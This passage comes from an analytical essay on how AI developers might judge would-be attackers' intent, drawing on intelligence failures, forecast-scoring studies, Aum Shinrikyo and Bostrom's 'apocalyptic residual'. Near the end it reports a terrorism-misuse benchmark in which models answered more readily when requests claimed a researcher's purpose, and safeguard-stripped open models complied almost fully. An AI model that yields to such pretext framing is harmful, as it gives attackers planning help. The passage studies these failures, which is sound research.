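Analysts can also work out how probable attacks would have to be to justify the cost of a security measure, instead of estimating how probable they are. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* did this for the extra money that the United States spent on domestic security after September 2001. To justify its cost, the spending would have had to stop 1,667 otherwise successful attacks every year, or more than four a day, which is doubtful even without an exact forecast of terrorism.

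A rough probability estimate is useful when its whole range falls on one side of the threshold for acting. If a defence is worth buying whenever the yearly chance of an attack is above 1%, an estimate of 2% to 20% is precise enough to decide. An estimate of 0.1% to 10% is not, and estimates for the rarest attacks are often at least that wide.

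## How well intelligence agencies have judged intent

SaferAI's security experts disagreed most about the numbers that depend on intent. If nobody can judge intent, a company gains little by rating it. Intelligence agencies have been trying to judge it for longer than anyone else. Outsiders can check their record by studying famous surprises or by scoring many ordinary forecasts, and the two methods give very different impressions.

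### Attacks that analysts thought unlikely

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began shipping large amounts of military equipment to Cuba, and American analysts had to judge how far it would go. On 19 September, in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), they concluded that Moscow valued Cuba mainly for political reasons. They accepted that ballistic missiles on the island would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but thought that putting them there was "incompatible with Soviet practice to date", as quoted in *Telegram 78480 from McCone, September 19*, one of that month's cables between the CIA and its director, John McCone. Their main reason, according to *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, was the risk that the United States would intervene.

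Khrushchev had already decided in May to send five regiments of missiles to Cuba, according to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*. So the analysts were right about Soviet capability but wrong about Soviet intent. Despite McCone's repeated warnings, they discounted the growing evidence until a spy plane photographed the launch sites in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Misjudged Cuba Buildup, Memos Say* (1992).

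Sherman Kent, who ran the board that wrote the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He argued that his analysts had reasoned well and that Khrushchev had blundered, since the Americans forced him to remove the missiles. The CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* calls the estimate one of the greatest blunders in the history of American intelligence. Both descriptions may be fair. Analysts who assume that an adversary weighs risks as they do will miss the adversaries who weigh them badly, and those are often the ones who start wars. Kent described many such mental traps in his article, but *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) concludes that knowing about them is not enough to avoid them.

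The CIA also misjudged some Soviet capabilities. In late October it thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were about 42,000, and it did not know that they had short-range nuclear weapons.

Israeli military intelligence made a similar mistake in 1973. Its officers saw the Egyptian army massing along the Suez Canal but rated the chance of war as low. They believed Egypt would not fight until it had bombers or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. But President Sadat had stopped waiting for such weapons. He planned to cross the canal and stop under the cover of his anti-aircraft missiles, and on 6 October he did so. An official commission under the judge Shimon Agranat later blamed the intelligence chiefs for clinging to their belief. They were right that Egypt lacked the aircraft for the war Israel expected,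 but they wrongly inferred Sadat's intent from that.

Egypt had made similar preparations in May of the same year. Israel's chief of staff ordered an expensive alert, although his intelligence officers thought war was unlikely, and no attack came. Because the officers had been right in May, it was probably harder to doubt them in October.

Before the Falklands war, Argentina clearly had the forces to overrun the islands, which fewer than a hundred British marines defended. In July 1981 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged that Argentina would probably try diplomatic and economic pressure first, and would use force only if it lost hope of getting the islands peacefully. The junta decided to invade only in the last days of March 1982, so even a spy inside it could not have reported the decision much earlier. Argentine troops landed on 2 April. The following year, a committee under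 Lord Franks concluded that the British government could not have foreseen an invasion on that date.

In July 1990 Iraq moved about 100,000 troops to the border of Kuwait, whose army was a fraction of that size. American satellites could photograph the troops, but Arab leaders told President Bush that Saddam Hussein was bluffing. Most analysts expected him at worst to seize an oilfield and two islands. Charles Allen, the CIA officer whose job was to warn of wars, disagreed and on 25 July put the chance of an attack at 60%. Iraq invaded on 2 August and took the whole country.

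In each of these cases the attacker plainly had the means, but most analysts thought it would find the attack too risky or not yet necessary. A government that planned only against capabilities would have been readier, but it would have had to pay for that readiness every year and everywhere it could be attacked. Argentina could have taken the Falklands as easily in 1975 or 1979 as it did in 1982, so Britain would have needed a garrison there all along like the much larger one it has kept since the war. Its other distant islands might also have needed garrisons.

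### When analysts misjudged capability

In October 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had destroyed its stocks more than a decade earlier, but concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to make such weapons again once sanctions ended. The agencies had therefore been roughly right about his long-term intent but badly wrong about Iraq's capability.

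Analysts were sure that Saddam wanted a bomb, which helped lead them to conclude that some aluminium tubes he had bought were parts for enriching uranium, when Iraq wanted them for rockets. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparison of how three countries judged nuclear programmes, adds that Iraq probably misled the Americans by being deliberately vague about its weapons to deter Iran.

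The agencies also remembered underestimating Iraq's nuclear programme, which inspectors found in 1991 to be much further along than anyone had thought. According to *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014), when political leaders demand to know how an agency missed something, it responds by raising the alarm more readily but gets no better at telling real dangers from false ones.

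American and British intelligence agencies judged Russia's intent in Ukraine correctly. From the autumn of 2021 they warned that Russia was preparing a full invasion, which began on 24 February 2022. They also expected Russia to win quickly, and American officials told members of Congress that Kyiv might fall within days, but the Ukrainians held the city.

French analysts made the opposite mistake, although they could see much the same troops. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said in March 2022 that his country's services had thought that conquering Ukraine would bring Russia monstrous losses, and that Russia had other options. The services were about right on the losses but, like the Israelis in 1973, wrongly assumed that the other side had made the same calculation.

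The American mistake was partly a misjudgment of the defenders' intent. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight and had been wrong. Will to fight depends on what people are ready to risk, which a count of tanks doesn't measure. A rating meant to cover only capability may therefore include a guess about intent, as RAND's scores for armed break-ins do.

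Israel misjudged both Hamas's capability and its intent before the attack of 7 October 2023, when Hamas killed about 1,200 people. More than a year earlier, Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for an assault much like the one that followed. Officers judged it to be beyond the group's abilities. They also believed that the fighting of 2021 had made Hamas more cautious and that it mainly wanted to keep governing Gaza. According to the army's own inquiry, the worst ground attack planners had imagined would come through eight points on the border, but Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes.

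The two mistakes reinforced each other. Officers who thought Hamas wanted quiet had little reason to ask whether it could carry out the plan, and officers who thought the plan was impossible could treat it as a boast. If errors in rating intent and capability tend to occur together like this, the second rating is a weaker check on the first than it seems.

### What leaders and agencies look at

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) offers an explanation of why governments read intent as they do. Yarhi-Milo studied which evidence people used to judge an adversary's long-term aims, drawing on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from three cases: British views of Nazi Germany, and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

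Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* found that leaders relied heavily on personal impressions. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler three times in September 1938 and came away thinking he was "a man who could be relied upon", though some of his ministers pointed to the promises Hitler had already broken. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev also changed his view of Soviet aims, but most people would now call his judgement sound. Prior beliefs mattered too. Carter's two chief advisers watched the same Soviet interventions in Africa and Afghanistan, and one saw a plan for expansion while the other saw opportunism.

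Intelligence agencies mostly counted weapons. In late 1937 Britain's chiefs of staff judged that the German army would probably not think itself strong enough for a land offensive before 1939 or 1940. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. That November the British military attaché in Berlin predicted war in the autumn of 1939. He was right about the timing, but he and the chiefs of staff had all assumed that Hitler would wait until he was ready.

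Yarhi-Milo thinks agencies judge intent from military capabilities because they have spent years learning to count weapons and have no straightforward way to find out what foreign leaders intend. She also noticed that American estimates of the Soviet Union could be circular. Analysts assumed something about Soviet intentions to forecast Soviet forces, then used the forecast as evidence about those intentions.

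If an analyst gives a country a high score for intent because it has many missiles, multiplying the capability and intent scores, as in Singer's formula, counts the missiles twice. A matrix of capability and intent adds information to a capability rating only if the intent scores draw on different evidence, such as how the adversary has behaved when good behaviour meant giving something up.

Yarhi-Milo deliberately did not ask which judgements were correct, so her study can't show whether leaders or agencies judge intent better. The ministers who looked at Hitler's record of broken promises did better than Chamberlain, who relied on his personal impressions, and the chiefs of staff, who relied on tables of military strength, but that is only one case.

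### Scoring ordinary forecasts

A single surprise is poor evidence of how well an agency forecasts. If analysts call an invasion unlikely and it happens, they may have reasoned badly, or they may have been right that the odds were against it. A better test is to collect many forecasts and check whether events the analysts called 20% likely happened about 20% of the time.

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked forecasts by the 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government against what happened. The analysts had given numerical probabilities for the forecasts in internal versions of their reports between 2005 and 2011. Many of the forecasts were directly about intent. One gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Two outside experts determined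 the outcomes.

Of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts, 94% gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0. The Canadian analysts scored 0.074. Where they were miscalibrated, they were too cautious, especially on difficult or important questions. Events they called 75% likely happened closer to 90% of the time.

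The 94% figure is not a reliable estimate of the accuracy of intelligence in general. Tetlock and Mellers point out that 96% of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead and that over half earned an almost perfect score, which suggests that many were easy. The experts also rated each question's difficulty after the event, when outcomes look more predictable.

The average score can also hide a disastrous error. Tetlock and Mellers remark that an analyst whose only mistake was missing World War III should not expect public acclaim. If one of the 1,514 forecasts had given a 1% chance to a war that then happened, the average score would have risen only from 0.074 to about 0.075.

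Mandel and Barnes also had to leave out many of the 3,881 judgements they started with, including explanations of past events, forecasts without numbers and forecasts too vague to check. They tested the effect of dropping the last two groups by counting doubtful cases as near misses or coin tosses, and the score stayed below 0.1. But they also dropped conditional forecasts ("if X happens, Y is likely"), which made up 15% of the total. A company deciding whether to publish a model needs this kind of forecast, because it wants to know what people will do if it publishes.

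A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, collected 3,622 Canadian forecasts, of which 2,013 were usable. The researchers converted the analysts' wording, such as "likely", into numbers. The forecasts were again accurate but too cautious, and the researchers found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the result. This answers part of the objection, but not the part about short horizons. Few other countries could supply such evidence, because most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*).

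Working in national security does not seem to make people good at judging probabilities. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) surveyed 1,894 officers and officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, asking them how likely various statements were to be true. Statements they rated 90% likely were true about 58% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. They were more prone to believe false statements than to reject true ones, which in their work could mean seeing threats that aren't there.

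The survey measured quick guesses, while the Canadian studies measured reports that managers and colleagues had reviewed over days or weeks and that the writers would have to defend. That probably accounts for much of the difference. If so, the accuracy came more from the procedure than from the people, and an AI company that asked a few of its staff what terrorists want should expect results closer to the survey's. Brief training could improve those results, since two minutes of it noticeably reduced the officials' overconfidence.

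### Predicting who would build a bomb

The Canadian forecasts covered all sorts of events, so American estimates of which countries wanted nuclear weapons are a better test of how well agencies judge intent over longer periods. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) checked almost 200 of these judgements from 1957 to 1966, most of which by default looked ten years ahead, and found that close to 80% were correct. Accuracy changed markedly over the period, as the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* shows.

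| Period | Judgements that a country would seek a bomb | Judgements that it would not |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 44% correct (of 32) | 64% correct (of 11) |
| 1960–66 | 84% correct (of 51) | 88% correct (of 105) |

In the 1950s the analysts thought countries such as Canada, Belgium, Sweden and Japan wanted to become nuclear powers. They were certain on 14 occasions and right on six of them. By the 1960s they had stopped making most of these mistakes. Miller thinks they improved mainly by learning from early failures. The improvement came before President Kennedy made nuclear weapons a higher priority, and new spy satellites can't explain it, because they mostly photographed other countries and could not show what a government wanted to do with a reactor.

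About a fifth of all the judgements were too vague to check, which is worth remembering whenever someone quotes the 80%.

The analysts could learn because they assessed the same governments repeatedly and could see within a few years whether they had been wrong about Sweden. Anyone assessing people who misuse AI models gets far less such feedback, since most of those people will never be noticed.

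*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* extends the comparison to American, British and West German judgements of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. The agencies did not usually exaggerate, except when they expected a country to copy a rival's weapons programme. The best clue to intent was a country's attitude to the treaties against nuclear weapons. This fits the idea that conduct is better evidence than hardware. More information about a government's intentions did not by itself improve the judgements.

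One British example shows how generous the scoring can be. In 1969 the Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years. India exploded its first device five years and four months later, so the prediction counts as correct. In a second report that year, the committee told ministers to expect six months' warning of an atmospheric test and longer for a full-scale underground one. It added that India could prepare a demonstration in secret. The 1974 test was underground, and India described it as peaceful. Ministers did not get the warning they had been told to expect.

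### Attackers nobody had picked out

Vandepeer objects that agencies can't judge the intentions of a group they don't know exists. He tested this objection on the September 2001 attacks in the United States, the 2002 Bali bombings and the 2005 London bombings, and he concludes that in each case the agencies failed to identify the people involved.

The signs of capability were no clearer than those of intent. The September 11 hijackers used passenger aircraft, which did not look like weapons. In South-East Asia, explosives were so widely available that Australian agencies could not confirm whether Jemaah Islamiyah had any. The London bombers made their explosives from ordinary materials without arousing suspicion. Ranking attackers by capability alone would not have found these attackers either.

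Rating attackers by both intent and capability gave a plainly wrong answer before the London bombings of July 2005. That spring, British analysts judged that no group had both the current intent and the capability to attack the country, and they lowered the national threat level. A parliamentary committee later found that even the lower level was perhaps higher than the intelligence warranted. The analysts had not lowered it further partly because of a worrying amount of activity that pointed to no particular plot. Vandepeer takes this as a sign that they didn't really trust their own criteria, and he may be right.

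He slightly overstates how invisible the attackers were, because agencies had identified some of them beforehand and given them too little weight. The CIA knew well before September 2001 that two of the hijackers were connected to al-Qaeda, and was slow to tell the FBI. British officers came across two of the four London bombers in 2004 while watching other plotters, and judged them less urgent.

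Rating individuals is hard mainly because so few of them are dangerous. Suppose ten people in a group of 100,000 want to commit a massacre, and investigators judge intent as accurately as the Canadian forecasts, which were right 94% of the time. They would flag about nine of the ten, but they would also wrongly flag about 6,000 harmless people. Real investigators would do worse, because they would know much less about each person than an analyst knows about a country such as Egypt.

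The agencies did much better with judgements about groups. Before 2001, American agencies had repeatedly warned that al-Qaeda had the capability and the intention to attack Americans. Before the Bali bombings, Australian agencies had given much the same warning about terrorists based in Indonesia, and had said that Australians could not expect to be exempt. These warnings were correct, but too general for anyone to know which nightclub or aircraft to protect.

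A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights doesn't have to protect a specific place, so a judgement about groups' intent could be enough. But that judgement would have to include rough numbers of attackers and attempts, which a statement like "Al-Qaeda wants to attack Americans" does not include.

### How wide the margins should be

The famous surprises make agencies look worse at judging intent than they are, because governments appoint commissions after an unexpected war but hardly ever when peace continues as expected. The Israeli officers who correctly saw no war coming in May 1973 would be forgotten if they hadn't been wrong in October. The 15 Canadian analysts got about 90 forecasts wrong in under seven years. A large agency with the same error rate would make hundreds of mistakes, and a handful of them would become famous. The seven cases therefore show how judgements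 of intent fail, but they are very weak evidence of how often.

The scored forecasts probably overstate agencies' accuracy, because researchers can only score forecasts that were clear and resolved soon enough to check. Still, they come from agencies' ordinary work and are far more accurate than guessing. Ignoring intent would discard that information and wouldn't avoid error, since analysts also badly misjudged capabilities in Iraq, Ukraine and Gaza.

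The margins should depend on what the judgement is for. The Canadian studies suggest that experienced analysts could be more confident when they assess what a known government will do over the next few months. The danger is in confident statements that somebody will not act. In Miller's data from the 1960s, after the improvement, analysts were certain 35 times that a country did not want or would not seek a bomb, and they were wrong three times (about 9%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 23%.

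So even when experienced analysts firmly judge that an adversary won't attack, there is still at least a few per cent chance that it will over the years the judgement covers. If a precaution is worth taking at a 1% chance of attack over the same period, that judgement is not enough reason to drop it. A planner can still use the judgement to decide which of several capable adversaries to prepare for first.

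## Small groups that want mass death

A government that starts a war risks its territory, its trade and its hold on power, so analysts who doubt that it will attack are usually right. Some small groups want many people to die and have no such reasons to hold back. They don't mind losing public sympathy or, in some cases, their own lives. These groups are rare, and ranking attackers by resources does not identify them.

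### Why most terrorists stop short

In November 1975, RAND analyst Brian Michael Jenkins testified to a California State Assembly committee on the question in the title of his paper, *Will terrorists go nuclear?* (Jenkins, 1975). He thought it unlikely, because terrorists "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". The evidence at the time supported him. Judith Miller points out in *Catastrophe Update* that none of the groups then in the news, such as the IRA in Northern Ireland and the Red Brigades in Italy, had killed in large numbers.

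Jenkins argued mainly from what terrorists wanted. In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (Jenkins, 1976), he wrote that mass casualties would not serve their goals and could turn the population against them. He expected hoaxes and minor incidents instead, since the word "nuclear" would frighten people by itself. He thought capability would grow as nuclear plants multiplied and technical knowledge spread, gradually making serious incidents more possible, but he relied on intent staying roughly as it was.

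Jenkins's remark that terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead, did not hold up. He recalled in The Washington Times (2007) that the restraints on mass killing had begun to weaken in the 1980s, and that by the 1990s his RAND colleagues were describing a "new terrorism" of religious fanatics determined to kill large numbers of people. He had already revised his remark in a 2006 chapter, RAND's *The New Age of Terrorism*, where he wrote that many terrorists now "want a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead".

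Even then he thought some terrorists were doing less harm than they could. He believed jihadists were ready to murder millions if necessary, but noted that they argued among themselves about whether it was acceptable to kill Muslims along with unbelievers, and whether beheadings did their cause more harm than good. They therefore still cared what some people thought of them.

Jenkins's reasoning suggests that violent groups commonly hold back because they need public support, want to survive, and care who dies. A group can lose one of these restraints and keep the others. A suicide bomber in a nationalist movement has given up his own life, but his commanders may worry a great deal about what their people will think. The permission that Williams calls authority depends heavily on such supporters. A group with no supporters to lose needs permission only from its leader.

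### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo came close to losing all three restraints. Shoko Asahara founded it in Tokyo in 1984 as a yoga school, and it grew to roughly 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia. Its recruits included chemists, doctors and engineers, most of whom had joined for spiritual training.

The sect turned to violence in stages. In 1988 a member died during a harsh religious exercise, and the leaders hid his death. Early the next year members killed a man who knew about it and wanted to leave. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for families trying to get their relatives back, along with his wife and baby son.

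Asahara still wanted public approval in February 1990, when he and 24 followers stood for parliament. All of them lost badly. Within about two months the sect was trying to spread a bacterial poison in Tokyo. The defeat probably didn't cause the violence, since the killings had already begun, but afterwards the leaders seem to have given up on winning people over.

Shoko Asahara, the leader of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, taught that a catastrophic war was coming and that his followers would survive it. He also taught that killing people could benefit them by stopping them from accumulating more bad karma. Anyone who believed this had no reason to care who died. The sect planned to make about 70 tonnes of the nerve agent sarin, far more than it would need to attack a particular enemy, but its plant never worked as intended.

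In June 1994 members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the sect. Seven people died, and an eighth died years later. The police first suspected a man who lived nearby, because he kept chemicals at home. He appeared to have the means, but he had no motive, and his wife was among those poisoned.

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo underground. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) reports that thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured. The trains were all heading for the district where the national police and several ministries have their headquarters. The sect's leaders had heard that the police were about to raid it and hoped to disrupt the raid. So the best-known attack by an apocalyptic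 group had an ordinary aim, to avoid arrest. The men who released the sarin also fled instead of dying with their victims. The sect still cared about its own survival, though it had stopped caring about public support and about who died.

Aum's sarin programme cost about $69 million, which puts it in Zhang's top money tier. Another of his examples in that tier is building a laboratory of the highest safety grade, where scientists study dangerous diseases in order to treat them. An institute that built one could also match Aum on most of his other attributes, with more than a hundred members, large facilities and years to work. His form has no attribute for intent, so it would not record that Aum, which released sarin on the Tokyo underground, wanted to kill people and the institute did not.

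The sect's spending was also a poor guide to how many people it could kill. The two sarin attacks killed about 21 people, so the programme cost more than $3 million per death. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000 and killed nearly 3,000 people, or about $300 per death.

A rating of intent would have separated Aum from a research institute, but only if someone had made one. There was evidence to base it on, since Asahara preached openly about the coming war, and former members and families had complained about the sect for years. But nobody had proved that it killed the Sakamotos, and the Japanese police were cautious about investigating a legally recognised religion. American officials told a Senate inquiry later in 1995 that their agencies had given the sect almost no attention.

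The sect's persistence after failure was another sign of intent. It tried repeatedly to make and spread biological weapons. When it tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, neighbours complained of a smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that these failures did not put the sect off. A group that wanted money or a change in the law would probably have looked for an easier method.

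### The apocalyptic residual

Aum's members found each other through a religion. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if people with such aims could act alone. He calls them the *apocalyptic residual*, meaning actors who would behave in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. In his main thought experiment, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. He argues that some people would destroy many cities, even though nearly everybody would be horrified by the idea.

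Bostrom thinks there is a small but real chance that a randomly chosen person has a motive for mass destruction, such as ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. He argues that if enough people have the means, some of them will also have the motive. He adds that the first attack would give others the idea.

Suppose one person in a million would carry out such an attack if able to. If 1,000 people had the means, the chance that at least one of them would attack would be about 0.1%. With a million people the chance would be 63%, and with ten million there would almost certainly be at least one attacker. An analyst could investigate 1,000 people one by one, and judging their intent would help decide which of them to watch. With ten million, the analyst would know that somebody wanted to attack but not who.

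The difficulty of an attack and the damage it does also matter. Bostrom imagines a weapon that five people with some skill could make in a year. If the weapon is a small nuclear bomb, he thinks most cities would probably survive. If it is a disease that could kill billions from a single release, one successful group would be enough, and he would expect civilisation to be destroyed within a few years. He mentions Aum and al-Qaeda as groups that sought both nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

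The weakest step is the assumption that people with the means to cause mass death are as likely to want it as a randomly chosen person. Dangerous skills have usually taken years of study and work among colleagues, and people who want to destroy the world may be less likely to get through that. A technology that removed the need for training would also remove this filter, so as the number of capable people grew, the share with ill intent could grow too. Aum is a different problem for the assumption, because most of its scientists were not looking for a chance to kill when they joined. Asahara gave them that aim after they already had the skills.

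Bostrom sees limited promise in trying to change people's motives. The astronomer Milan Ćirković is more hopeful, and in a reply to Bostrom he proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual through deradicalisation. The arithmetic above gives some support to both, because reducing the number of people with bad intentions helps a good deal while few people are capable, but hardly at all once very many are. If a million people had the means, halving the share of such people to one in two million would cut the chance from 63% to 39%. If ten million did, the chance would still be above 99% after the same reduction.

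Nobody knows the real share. Bostrom leaves open whether any technology as dangerous as his examples exists, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does.

### Nihilistic violent extremists

In 2025 the FBI began to use the term *nihilistic violent extremists* for people whose crimes come mainly from "a hatred of society at large" and a wish to see it collapse. Earlier categories sorted extremists by cause, such as white supremacy or opposition to abortion. The new category is closer to a rating of intent, since it describes what a person wants to happen to society.

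The category is much wider than Bostrom's, however. It includes members of 764, an online network that mostly blackmails children into hurting themselves or making sexual images. By May 2025 the FBI had more than 250 investigations into people linked to the network. Few of these people seem to be planning to kill thousands, so counting every case in the category as a would-be mass killer would greatly overestimate the threat.

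On 17 May 2025 Guy Bartkus, 25, blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. In a recording he complained that nobody had asked his consent before bringing him into existence. His views resembled *pro-mortalism*, the belief that it is better for living things to die soon because life contains so much suffering. Prosecutors charged a man in Washington state, who they said shared these views, with sending him chemicals. The man died in custody before trial.

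Bartkus had plainly given up on his own survival. His beliefs gave him an argument for killing almost anyone, yet he attacked a particular clinic on a day when it had no patients. The head of the FBI's Los Angeles office said that he had "nihilistic ideations" and that the attack was targeted. Bartkus also tried to film it, so he wanted people watching, as Jenkins argued in 1975 that terrorists do.

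Ranking attackers by resources would put Bartkus near the bottom and Aum at the top, although both had philosophies in which death was good for the victim. The ranking would match the damage Bartkus could do in 2025 and Aum could do in 1995. It would be less useful for predicting what either would do with a new capability, which a developer needs to know before a release.

According to federal investigators, Bartkus also asked an AI chat program about explosives, but that doesn't establish that he needed it. People made car bombs long before chatbots, and he had help from another person.

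### What the models were willing to answer

By 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based organisation that helps technology companies deal with terrorist use of their services, had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which somebody used AI as an operational assistant. These cases involved at least 11 different tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. They show that violent people use these products, but not how many of the deaths would have happened without AI. The count also leaves out undiscovered plots.

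In 2026 the organisation also ran a pilot benchmark to see which models would help terrorists. It listed 152 ways terrorists could misuse AI, tested 26 of them, and graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 with open weights and four closed. To judge uplift, it compared each model's answer with the results of equivalent web searches run by software.

About a third of the answers gave meaningful help beyond what the searches found. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they first warned or refused but then gave the material anyway. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but answered about two-thirds of requests about topics such as planning and avoiding detection. Developers seem to have concentrated on the most obvious questions.

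The testers wrote three versions of each request, one stating a wish to do harm, one giving no purpose, and one claiming to come from a researcher. The models complied with 17% of the requests that stated a wish to do harm and 42% of those that claimed to come from a researcher, though the technical content was the same. The models in effect rated the user's intent from one sentence the user wrote. Intelligence agencies try to judge intent from years of conduct and still make mistakes, so it isn't surprising that a model does badly with so little evidence.

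Two of the open models, with their safeguards already removed, complied with 89% and 100% of requests. A declared wish to kill people made little or no difference to their compliance.

Models might comply more often in practice than they did in the pilot, because each test was one question with no follow-up, and an ordinary user would try again after a refusal. But most of the models were open and two had no safeguards, so the overall rate is weak evidence about any particular product in common use. The organisation also designed, ran and graded the test itself. Its graders judged whether answers were more helpful than a web search, which doesn't show whether a person could act on them.

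Tech Against Terrorism also worries that models could encourage would-be attackers. Over a long conversation, a model might resolve someone's doubts or take a plan seriously when no friend would. If so, a release could affect intent as well as capability. Capability tiers don't account for that effect, and neither do most estimates of uplift. The evidence so far is mostly individual cases, and the effect would be very hard to test.

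### Hands-on skill

The main reason to doubt that AI has made much difference to the worst attacks is that laboratory work takes practice. Written instructions leave out much of what an experienced worker knows, such as how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample clean. Researchers call this *tacit knowledge*. Zhang cites a 2014 study by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that identifies it as a binding constraint on weapons programmes, including those that governments ran.

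Aum is the main example from outside government. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) uses interviews with senior members, some of them on death row, to examine the sect's difficulties in making chemical and biological weapons. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, as saying that growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. This fits the sect's record, since it had a capable chemist and killed people with sarin, while its head of biology had been a graduate student working on viruses and his weapons are not known to have killed anyone.

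In 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had worked with anthrax for decades, but he killed himself before he could be tried, and some scientists doubt the case. If the FBI was right, one experienced man with little money killed people with anthrax, which Aum lacked the skill to do despite its wealth. Some of the letters also told the reader to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender, unlike Aum, was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

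But Bleek counts these as the only two known cases of anyone outside a government trying to make and spread biological weapons of this type. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the sect a key data point because there are so few. Two cases can illustrate the argument about hands-on skill, but they are too few to show how much of that skill a model could replace.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that gives more direct evidence. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps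 of making a virus, using a harmless one. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant among all the volunteers. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if much of the skill is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Over the eight weeks, the volunteers with AI became less convinced that it was helping them.

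The result is weaker evidence against uplift than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing. In an analysis they had not originally planned, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks, even when they didn't finish. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect on beginners, but it does not rule out a modest one.

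More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult without a teacher. This qualifies the argument from hands-on skill, because some practical skills may be easier to learn alone than specialists assume.

The volunteers had some advantages over Aum and some disadvantages. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which real attackers would have to obtain in secret, and nobody was trying to catch them. But they were paid by the hour, worked for at most 156 hours and were forbidden to study at home, while Aum kept trying for about five years. The models had their safety filters switched off, so they were more like an altered open model than an ordinary commercial chatbot.

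The trial used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced with more capable ones, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. In the trial that Zhang describes, which also used models from 2025, AI made novices about four times as accurate on written questions, so those models seem to have improved novices' knowledge much more than their practical skill. A developer with a newer model can't assume that the gap is still as wide without running the laboratory test again.

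The need for hands-on skill protects people much less against simpler attacks. Bartkus did not need to grow anything. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, models helped most readily with planning and avoiding detection, which would be useful to almost any attacker. If neither public anger nor death would stop an attacker, the remaining obstacles are skill, materials and the police, so a model that helped him overcome any of these would matter more for him than for most users.

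## Criminals who want money

Unlike Aum Shinrikyo, a gang that extorts companies has to care a little about who dies and what the public thinks of it, because it needs victims who will pay and it wants to stay out of prison. Wanting money therefore limits how much harm a criminal seeks in any one attack. It also makes him attack far more often, since he will want another ransom next month, whereas a terrorist may plan for years and act once.

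### Why a gang keeps its promises

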